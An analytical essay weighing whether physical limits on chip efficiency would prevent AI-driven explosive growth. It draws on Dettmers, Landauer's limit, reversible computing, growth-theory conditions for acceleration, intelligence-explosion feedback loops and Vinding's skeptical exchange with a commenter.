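The strongest recent case that chips have already reached a limit comes from Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used methods for running AI models at low precision. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, he argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Since then, he says, designers have relied on features they can add only once. He lists 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, high-bandwidth memory, and units that fetch data in the background.

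Dettmers's main reason is the time and energy it takes to move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the data still has to be moved from memory, and a larger memory is on average further away. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough. He also thinks 4 bits is about as low as precision can usefully go, because any further change would save memory but slow computing, or the reverse. He thinks better connections between the chips in a rack would still help, but those gains may run out in 2026 or 2027.

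The claim about 2018 does not fit the price data. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the GB300 in late 2025 bought 3.7 times as much computation as a dollar spent on the A100, a 2020 chip, in early 2023. Lower precision alone can't explain the gain, because Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide therefore gets the same score. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was in 2016.

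Dettmers could reply that block-multiplying circuits and better memory produced much of this improvement and that designers have now used them up. The price series ends in December 2025, the month of his essay, which is too early to test his forecast. There is little later evidence. Epoch AI's shipment figures for Google imply that computing power per chip rose about 20% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but a more powerful chip may also use more electricity and cost more. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than capacity for arithmetic, so memory and communication between chips were still improving, but Dettmers expected those improvements to continue until about 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chips will provide a better test once buyers have used them for a while.

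Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied in a post. According to the company's summary of it, *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and answering users' requests often uses less than 10%. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could therefore yield about ten times as much useful work. Together AI sells access to AI chips, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but low utilisation is a well-known problem.

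Much of Dettmers's argument holds despite Fu's reply. Chips often sit idle waiting for data, as Dettmers describes. Raising utilisation from 20% to 80% would be a one-time, fourfold gain, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The hardware seems to have kept improving after 2018, contrary to Dettmers's claim, but he seems to be right that several of the easiest improvements are nearly finished.

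### The limit of conventional silicon

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents each bit as an electric charge and turns most of that charge's energy into heat whenever the bit changes. Ho and colleagues estimated how little energy such a chip could use for one 4-bit operation. They found that the losses that matter come from switching the transistors and charging the wires between them.

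transistor energy = energy per switch × number of switches

wire energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge that a wire holds per volt. Ho and colleagues gave a range for each quantity, and this example uses the middle of each range (the geometric mean). A switch then uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and one operation needs 300 switches, so the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Each of the 300 wires is 49 nanometres long and runs at about a quarter of a volt. Together the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, almost the same as the transistors.

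The total corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues' estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because they drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges, and in most of them one of the two losses was much larger than the other. They left out the current that leaks through switched-off transistors. Leakage was once a serious worry, but newer transistor shapes have cut it by several orders of magnitude.

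The number of switches matters most because it affects both losses. The low end of the range is 30 switches, because the simplest 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors and perhaps a tenth of them change state in each operation. The high end is 3,000, because real chips need extra circuitry to direct the work and avoid errors. Moving from the middle of the range to either end would raise or lower the limit tenfold.

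Voltage is the other large uncertainty. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Cutting that to 0.1 volts would reduce wire losses 49-fold, but some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and at that voltage the losses would only halve. Ho and colleagues put the combined uncertainty at about a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude) either way. The limit is therefore probably between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, with a central estimate of about 200 times.

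Even the middle figure depends on how the comparison treats precision. Ho and colleagues measured the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and assumed that a 4-bit operation would take a sixteenth of the energy, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The limit is 207 times that. If the H100 instead performed only four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones with the same energy, the limit would be about 840 times its efficiency. The physical limit is the same in both cases, but in the second, today's chips are less efficient at 4-bit arithmetic, so a redesign could improve them more.

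Real chips will probably stop short of this limit. The calculation covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from memory, which already uses much of the energy. A chip near the limit would also have to run at very low voltage, which makes transistors slower and more prone to errors. But Ho and colleagues excluded several technologies that might do better, including optical connections, carbon nanotubes and circuits that compute inside the memory.

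Computation per dollar has more room to grow than computation per joule. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If the hardware became free, computation per dollar would rise elevenfold with no change in energy efficiency. Combined with the 207-fold gain in computation per joule, the total gain would be about 2,200-fold. After that, computation could become cheaper only if the price of electricity fell.

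### Landauer's limit

A different technology might avoid the losses in CMOS, but any computer that erases information has to release some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed this in 1961. Before erasure, a bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. Physicists measure the number of possible states by entropy, which is k × ln 2 for two equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and zero for one. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat equal to

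E = k × T × ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought estimates the limit by counting the bits that an operation erases. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, plus a few in intermediate steps. Rounding up to 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10¹³, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If efficiency grew 40% a year, reaching the limit would take about 44 years.

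The result depends mainly on how many bits each operation erases and how much energy each erasure really takes:

| Assumption | Limit, FLOP per joule | Room above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation, at Landauer's minimum energy | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million times |
| 10 erasures, at 10 to 100 times the minimum | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 30,000 to 300,000 times |
| 300 erasures, at the minimum | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 times |
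| 300 erasures, at 60 times the minimum | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS, including wires | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 470 times |

The second row includes extra energy for reliability, because at Landauer's minimum the random motion of atoms would constantly flip bits. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that minimum. The number of erasures is also larger, because a real multiplier produces and discards many internal signals. These two adjustments account for most of the gap between Landauer's limit and the limit for CMOS. A future technology would have to avoid both problems to get close to 3 × 10¹⁹.

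Cooling the chip does not help much. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, each erasure needs about a quarter as much energy as at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from the chip to room temperature, which cancels the saving. Real refrigerators use more, so a cold chip saves energy overall only if the cold also reduces other losses, such as resistance in the wires.

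### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information, so a computer that lost none could in principle use less energy. An ordinary adder that receives 3 and 5 outputs 8, which doesn't show whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A reversible adder outputs both 8 and 3. The other input must then have been 5, so the circuit has lost no information.

But the leftover numbers pile up, and erasing them would use the energy the computer had saved. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a solution in 1973. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which returns all the leftovers to their starting values. This takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory for the intermediate results.

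The circuits also have to recover the energy in their wires. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and then loses the energy as heat. A reversible chip moves the charge in and out gradually and reuses most of the energy, which is called adiabatic switching. Moving the charge ten times more slowly cuts the loss in the wires roughly tenfold. But each circuit then does only a tenth as much work per second, so an operator would need ten times as many circuits to do the same computing. Reversible computing would therefore save energy by using more hardware, which makes sense only if chips are cheap and electricity is scarce.

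Researchers at MIT built simple reversible processors in the 1990s, and in 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing produced a test chip meant to recover part of the energy used in an arithmetic circuit. Such a chip is still far from a processor that could run a large AI model. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantially redesigning CMOS hardware, including precise control over when each signal arrives.

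### How much does AI already help to design chips?

AI has so far helped mainly with particular steps in chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) describe a system they trained at Google to arrange the blocks of a chip so that the wires between them stay short. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as those engineers took months to make. Google has used the system, later named AlphaChip, for several generations of its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed the comparison and reported that older layout methods did as well or better, while Google replied that those researchers had not trained the system properly.

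In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's forthcoming chips. Engineers checked the change and adopted it. The circuit was already highly optimised, so this is evidence that AI can find improvements experts have missed. But removing a few bits from one circuit contributes very little to the 40% that chips gain each year.

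Together AI reports that current AI models, guided by people, already help to write fast low-level software for GPUs. Such software gets more useful work out of existing chips and could close some of the utilisation gap that Fu describes, but it does not raise the physical limit on chip efficiency.

Dettmers doubts that even a superintelligence would speed up the development, manufacture and testing of high-bandwidth memory. He does not estimate how much of the time this work takes is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for factories to process and test each new design. AI could shorten the thinking quite quickly, but the waiting would shrink only if AI could replace some factory trials with accurate simulations, or if companies built more test lines and ran trials side by side.

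## Does growth that keeps accelerating need better hardware?

If AI learned to design better chips, those chips could run more AI researchers, who could then improve the chips again. This feedback could make growth speed up year after year, which copying existing machines cannot do. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy that fully automates production but not research, so that machines can replicate themselves. With fixed technology and constant returns to scale, such an economy settles at a steady growth rate, however high, so its technology must also improve for growth to keep accelerating.

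After full automation, growth could probably accelerate without better chips, though perhaps slowly at first, if software, robots or production methods improved instead. A growing number of unimproved chips could run the AI researchers who develop these improvements.

### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for acceleration from a standard model of research and growth. They write output as

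Y = A × K^β

K now stands for all physical inputs, including the chips and robots that do people's work, and β measures the returns to them. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. A is the level of technology, which research raises:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. For progress to stay steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^φ, so in the long run technology is proportional to R^(λ/φ). If the economy doubles research effort and physical inputs together, output eventually rises by a factor of 2 to the power of λ/φ + β. Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, and so if

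λ/φ + β > 1

For λ/φ, Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.32 for the whole American economy. Doubling research effort then raises the level of technology by about 25%. If doubling physical inputs doubles output, doubling both physical inputs and research effort multiplies output by about 2.5. The economy would reach the threshold even if β were 0.68. Doubling physical inputs would then multiply output by only 1.6, but the better technology would multiply it by another 1.25, and 1.6 × 1.25 is 2. The inputs in Hanson's model had a total exponent of 0.77, so it would also reach the threshold if its technology responded to research in this way.

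Growth that meets the condition can still accelerate slowly. In their appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu show that the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1 − 1/d), where Y is output and d is the total exponent. If d is 1.32, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18%. An economy that started out growing at 30% a year would take about seven years to reach 60%, and by then its output would be about 17 times its starting level. With Hanson's returns, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by only 6%.

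A covers anything that gets more output from the same inputs, so a new factory layout counts as much as a new chip if it saves as many inputs. The estimate of 0.32 comes from an economy whose chips were improving, so returns might be lower if chips stopped improving. But when β is close to 1, returns could be much lower and still meet the condition.

### More chips can mean more researchers

This condition comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which technology can keep advancing at a steady pace only if research effort keeps rising. While research depended on people, long-run growth therefore roughly followed population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this fits history fairly well, since growth stopped accelerating after the demographic transition. AI would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because an economy could add researchers by building chips.

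The number of AI researchers could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. If the estimate is right, doubling the number of chips would add another 20 million researchers, even if the chips were no better.

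More copies of an AI researcher do not make each copy more able, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. More chips let AI do more of the work it can already do. They help with the remaining tasks only if developers use them to train more capable systems.

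Chan and colleagues make a similar point about mediocre researchers and geniuses but draw a more optimistic conclusion. If numbers cannot replace talent, improving AI's ability is worth more than the usual models assume. This weakens the case for adding copies but strengthens the case for better software.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The table gives the paper's estimates of how long each loop takes, how much it returns, and how likely it is to produce accelerating progress on its own.

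| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Doublings of output for each doubling of input | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better machines for making them | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 5, but fewer for thinking alone | 65% |
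| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | 1, or more if robots improve | 80% |

They expect AI to take over software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data to automate them. Chip research would probably come later, because experienced engineers outside the AI companies pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices, and hardware experiments have to be done physically. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

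The loops could combine into three kinds of intelligence explosion, meaning a period of very rapid progress in AI. A software explosion would need only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion would also need the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion would need all three. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with the chip technology loop added and 90% with all three, if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere. An explosion that needed chip factories would start more slowly than one in software alone, but new chips would also make further software improvements possible.

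The odds are rough judgements. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains the reasoning behind them qualitatively and draws on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published.

Bloom and colleagues' data support the figure of five for chips, even though they found that chip research had become much harder. The 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. The chip technology loop may be strong but short-lived, though. The 200-fold improvement that remains in conventional silicon is less than eight doublings, so at the historical rate of return, tripling research effort would use it all up.

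Copying alone gives steady growth, so the chip production loop makes growth accelerate only if the robots, or the factories that make them, also improve. Scarcer raw materials work against acceleration, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that innovation has historically more than made up for them. Their 80% therefore means they expect robots to get better at making robots, with or without better chips.

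They consider several sequences plausible. Software progress might never accelerate without more hardware, in which case an explosion would begin at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speed up as factories multiplied. Software might instead quickly improve about a thousandfold, then stall until chip factories caught up. In their fastest case, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to develop chips and build factories much sooner.

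### How the loops reinforce each other

A feedback loop too weak to make growth accelerate on its own can still contribute to acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model two such loops. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector, such as software, help researchers in others, such as hardware. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, which they define as a growth rate that keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

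A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how the contributions add up. Suppose AI does all software research, and each doubling of the AI workforce yields only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, the low end of the range Epoch AI found across several fields. Each round of improvement would then be smaller than the last, and progress would slow.

Now suppose that AI also does 5% of chip research. Doubling the AI workforce then raises the effort in that sector by roughly 5% of a doubling. Each doubling of effort yields five doublings of output, so chips improve by 0.25 doublings. Better chips and better software both allow the economy to run more AI researchers, so the gains add up to 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05 doublings. Each doubling of the AI workforce now leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

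The economic loop can also make progress accelerate without better chips. Suppose chips don't improve, but each doubling of the AI workforce raises output enough to pay for 0.3 doublings in the number of chips. The total is then 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1, so progress again accelerates. In this example, having more chips makes up for not having better ones, and only software still has to improve.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output. Six years is therefore best read as the time before the model breaks down. Because the model starts with software research already fully automated, it does not predict when an explosion would begin.

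They also find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over other tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible but add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list two closely related problems as future work: estimating the condition for acceleration once economic feedback is included, and modelling software, hardware and data as separate research sectors.

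Much of this literature also comes from the same few people. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both the network model paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

### Could better software replace better chips?

Software has recently improved much faster than chips. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that every 4.5 months, better software alone halves the computing needed to train an AI system to a given ability. Computation per dollar of chips takes about 1.7 years to double, and in that time software improving at this pace would become about 23 times as efficient. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a slower rate, with software efficiency tripling each year, which would still make software more than six times as efficient over the same period.

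Software may also have more room to improve than hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it could become about 10¹² times as efficient. They assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ FLOP, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning efficiency would account for five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven are possible, though that part is very speculative. Even a ten-thousandfold improvement, which would leave software a tenth as efficient as human learning, would be more than conventional silicon has left.

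Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software could improve if the number and quality of chips stayed the same. Without extra hardware, all the feedback has to come from research, so λ/φ alone must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. They call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas, Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for φ.

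If AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, and so

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^φ = A^0.39

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and software would be several hundred times as efficient.

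The estimate of 17 months for a tenfold acceleration assumes that λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is generous, because in practice researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the acceleration would still take only about 23 months.

The value of r matters more. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r go as low as 0.73 in one area and 0.38 in another. If r were 0.73 and φ stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take 21% longer than the one before, and the first nine doublings would take about eight years rather than the 17 months at the central estimate.

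Software also cannot replace machines that act on the physical world. A better algorithm may let the same chips control more robots, but someone still has to build the robots, mills and power plants. Output can accelerate only if better software leads to better or cheaper physical equipment, or provides services that need little equipment.

### Are the returns to research high enough?

The main doubt about software progress on a fixed stock of chips is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report, based on limited data, that a software explosion is impossible if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Additional AI researchers would then spend their time waiting for experiments. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Small tests can miss problems that appear only in large systems, but developers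 already use very small tests to predict some results.

The historical estimates of r may also attribute to software some gains that came from hardware. Developers had more computing power every year while improving their algorithms, and some improvements work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little. With a fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower than these estimates.

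These objections are much weaker if the number of chips keeps growing. More chips would allow more and larger experiments, as they did during the period the estimates cover. Software could then substitute for improvements in each chip without also having to substitute for new data centres.

A shortage of training data could slow progress too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support today's pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can learn mathematics and programming from their own successful attempts, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments. AI could therefore become very good at improving AI before it is as good at improving factories and mines.

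Time is another constraint, since training runs can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades from one development cycle to the next. If it is above 1, the effect grows, but once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly. The paper also shows that companies that share their advances can push the whole field above 1 even if none of them would get there alone.

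For the economy as a whole, the condition depends heavily on returns to physical inputs. Research contributes only 0.32 to the total, so it could not produce acceleration without growth in those inputs. If scarce land, energy or minerals reduced β to 0.6, the total would be 0.92, and growth would gradually slow.

The formulas might also fail at such speeds. Economists have tested them in economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not hold for far larger amounts of research. Some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are. Erdil and Besiroglu add that institutions may explain more of economic history than the number of researchers does, in which case a larger AI workforce would matter less. They still regard increasing returns as a relatively strong argument for explosive growth, because the theory explains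 several features of economic history and leaves considerable room for error.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Their conclusion is about software, and there is much less evidence on how quickly AI would improve the industrial machinery an economy needs to accelerate its physical output.

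### Learning by doing

Costs can also fall because manufacturers gain experience. Workers find faster ways to assemble a product, engineers remove faults from the production line, and suppliers learn to make better parts. Economists call this learning by doing, and they measure it by how much costs fall each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

*The industrial explosion* uses this idea to estimate how quickly a growing population of robots would speed up its own growth. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates that chemical industries halved their costs after production doubled one to ten times, and hardware industries after it doubled one to 2.5 times. The investment firm ARK Invest estimated one doubling for robots but did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

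Suppose the cost of a robot halves every n doublings. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of robots raised to the power 1/n, and each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives the following results:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Increase in robots before their number doubles monthly | Time taken |
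|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12-fold | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 79% | 1,700-fold | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 87% | 250,000-fold | 7 years |
| 10 | 93% | 60 billion-fold | 14 years |

If experience lowers costs in this way, making more hardware also leads to better hardware. Even if an economy tried only to copy its machines, the copies would get cheaper, so technology would not stay fixed as it does in models of pure replication. This does not require better chips, although chipmakers would gain experience too.

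But the historical evidence is less direct than the table suggests. Costs fall as production rises, but research and better materials also lower costs over the same years. If production doubled in one year instead of ten, manufacturers might not get ten years of improvements. Davidson and Hadshar also take some of their figures from Bloom and colleagues, including three doublings for the whole economy. Those figures measure the response to research effort rather than production, so they apply only if research grows as fast as the number of robots.

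Cheaper robots would not be enough either, because robots and data centres make up so little of Binder's fully automated economy that even free labour would barely speed up its growth. To double the growth rate, the economy would have to halve the cost of nearly everything that goes into new factories, mines and power plants. Chips would help mainly by running the AI that redesigns the other inputs.

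### How fast could growth become?

Growth cannot accelerate forever, since machines take time to build other machines. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how short that time might become. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build anything else. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days, while rat populations take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that the shortest doubling time for machines that could rebuild a modern economy is days or weeks.

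The comparison shows that complex objects can replicate quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they produce only more of their own kind. A self-replicating industry would have to extract its own materials and make turbines, cables and chips, perhaps with very small machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that robots would reach doubling times of less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them. This depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If the number of robots initially doubles every year, growth must become 365 times faster for it to double every day. A million robots would have to become 365 million if costs halved each time the number of robots doubled, and about 50 trillion if halving costs took three doublings. If it took five, there would have to be roughly 800 million robots for every person alive. Their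 claim is plausible in the middle of their range, but at the slow end the robots would have to be extremely small.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think AI's effective compute might eventually double every day or so. They start from recent growth of about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years (about 150 weeks). Ten daily doublings would give the same increase in a week and a half, a hundred times faster. They offer this as a theoretical maximum, not a forecast. Some software improvements might take only a day to develop and test, but they find it hard to say whether chip technology could ever improve that quickly.

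## Do limits on efficiency matter if quantity can scale?

Vinding doubts that growth will explode, largely because he thinks chips and many other machines are close to the best that physics allows. His critics answer that an economy can build more of them. Sunlight on Earth could power about eight doublings of the world economy with ordinary solar panels, enough for two decades of growth at 30% a year. More efficient chips would add little to that total unless each AI worker needs much more computation than a human brain seems to use.

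### Why Vinding doubts an explosion

In his 2021 essay, Vinding points out that few economists expect an explosion and that long-range projections mostly show growth continuing to slow. Hanson is an exception, but the economist Bryan Caplan called his arguments for much faster growth "astoundingly weak". Most of Vinding's case concerns technology, and he does not treat the majority view as decisive.

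Much of recent growth has come from information technology, driven by Moore's law. Vinding expected Moore's law to end within a few years and thought it unclear whether another kind of chip would replace silicon. He did not expect software to make up for this, because software seems to improve largely as fast as hardware allows. Other machines also have little room to become more efficient. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, and the best solar panels capture more than 40% of the energy in sunlight, so none of these can become ten times as efficient.

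Vinding's later post also argues that explosive growth would probably need an explosion in energy production, because world output and world energy use have grown together. Producing that much energy would take an enormous amount of new hardware, even if every power plant were a copy of an existing one, and he sees no reason why better software would lead to it. He also notes that the world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% in the 2010s. It has doubled about three times since 1960, and he says that at every earlier point in history, three doublings led to faster growth.

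Vinding gives a probability below 20% that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year. That would be much faster than 30% annual growth. Even Binder's figures for an electric economy imply a doubling time of about 21 months, so someone could agree with Vinding that doubling within a year is unlikely and still expect explosive growth.

### What happened to supercomputers after 2021?

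Vinding also cites the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The speed of the machine in 500th place grew exponentially from the early 1990s to 2010, then grew more slowly. Growth in the speed of the fastest machine and in the combined speed of all 500 also slowed, from about 2013. By 2021, all 500 machines combined were slower than the fastest one alone would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Vinding thinks this pattern is what we should expect as Moore's law nears its end.

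But a supercomputer's speed depends on both the number and quality of its chips. The slowdown could mean that chips were improving more slowly, that governments had stopped buying ever larger machines, or both. The list also ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which AI hardly uses, and AI companies rarely submit their machines.

Growth in the computing power of the largest AI machines did not slow down. Pilz and colleagues found that it was 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, mostly because the machines used more electricity. Vinding had also written that the rapid growth in computing for the largest training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018. He thought much of it had been unsustainable, because the AI company DeepMind lost more than a billion dollars from 2016 to 2018. Computing for the largest runs has since grown about fourfold a year. At the rate Epoch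 AI expects for 2026, the AI industry will take less than ten hours to invest as much as DeepMind lost in those three years.

Vinding was right that some kinds of hardware progress had slowed. Transistors are shrinking much more slowly than they used to, and the energy efficiency of the leading AI machine rose only 16% a year between Summit and Colossus. The boom that followed his essay came mainly from buying more hardware, which supports his critics' claim that total computing can surge while efficiency improves slowly. But it doesn't show how long that can last, because AI companies were drawing on a much larger economy that was growing at its usual pace.

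### The reply: build more of it

The commenter who replied to Vinding's later post was unsure whether chip efficiency would hardly improve or would improve greatly, for example through stacking circuits in three dimensions. The commenter based the case for an explosion on more hardware and better software, so limits on chip efficiency would matter little.

Vinding replied that he had meant "an explosion in hardware" to include quantity, and that a huge expansion was even less likely without large efficiency gains. Efficiency gains drove much of past growth. Once they end, he argued, more computing will cost more than investors are used to, and the money available to invest will also grow more slowly. He accepted that an economy might in theory expand by adding more hardware, but thought the cost could be prohibitive.

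Without efficiency gains, growth would be slower, but it could still be fast. If chips stopped improving, their price would stop falling, but it would rise only if something they depend on, such as energy, became scarce. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a constant price still produces explosive growth if it is low enough. If cloud companies' spending kept growing at its recent pace, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year without efficiency gains, compared with 2.2-fold with them.

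The commenter then argued that AI would make quantity grow faster than it has in the past. People are still the best workers for many tasks that growth depends on, and an economy can't quickly produce more people. Training a new worker takes about 20 years, investors can't pay for extra births and collect the returns, and people work only about eight hours a day. Once AI and robots can do the same tasks, none of these limits applies. The commenter sees this as an enormous gain in efficiency, because the economy could make a skilled worker in days instead of decades, even with no improvement in computation per joule.

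### Why would the next machines be different?

Vinding agreed that AI and robots would at some point match people at these tasks. But he replied that machines have been taking over tasks for a long time, and that growth slowed even though computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic for decades. He asked why automating the next tasks should affect growth differently. The number of industrial robots, he noted, grows by about 12% a year. If robots eventually became the working population and kept growing at that rate, the economy might not grow any faster than 12% a year.

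The commenter thought today's robot growth was a poor guide to future growth, because general-purpose robots are still mostly a research project and a technology's growth before it beats its rivals doesn't help much to predict its growth afterwards. In 1975, for example, asking when personal computers would overtake other office equipment would have been a better way to forecast their spread than extrapolating their sales. Vinding replied that a technology like nuclear fusion has one product and either beats its rivals or doesn't, whereas robots do many kinds of work and overtake people at one task after another, so their numbers might never jump.

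Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for partial automation suggests an answer to Vinding's question. If tasks substitute poorly for one another and machines are plentiful, output is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that people still do. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks every decade, output rises by 23% (about 2% a year) when people's share falls from 100% to 90%, and fourfold (15% a year) when it falls from 20% to 10%. The same progress in automation raises output much more near the end because each remaining human task limits the output of more machines.

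Decades of slow growth are therefore compatible with rapid growth later, even without a sudden breakthrough. But this answer depends on machines eventually doing nearly everything and on there being enough of them. It also supports part of Vinding's view, that growth has many bottlenecks and intelligence is only one of them. If energy or chip factories replace people as the scarce input, output will grow only as fast as the supply of that input.

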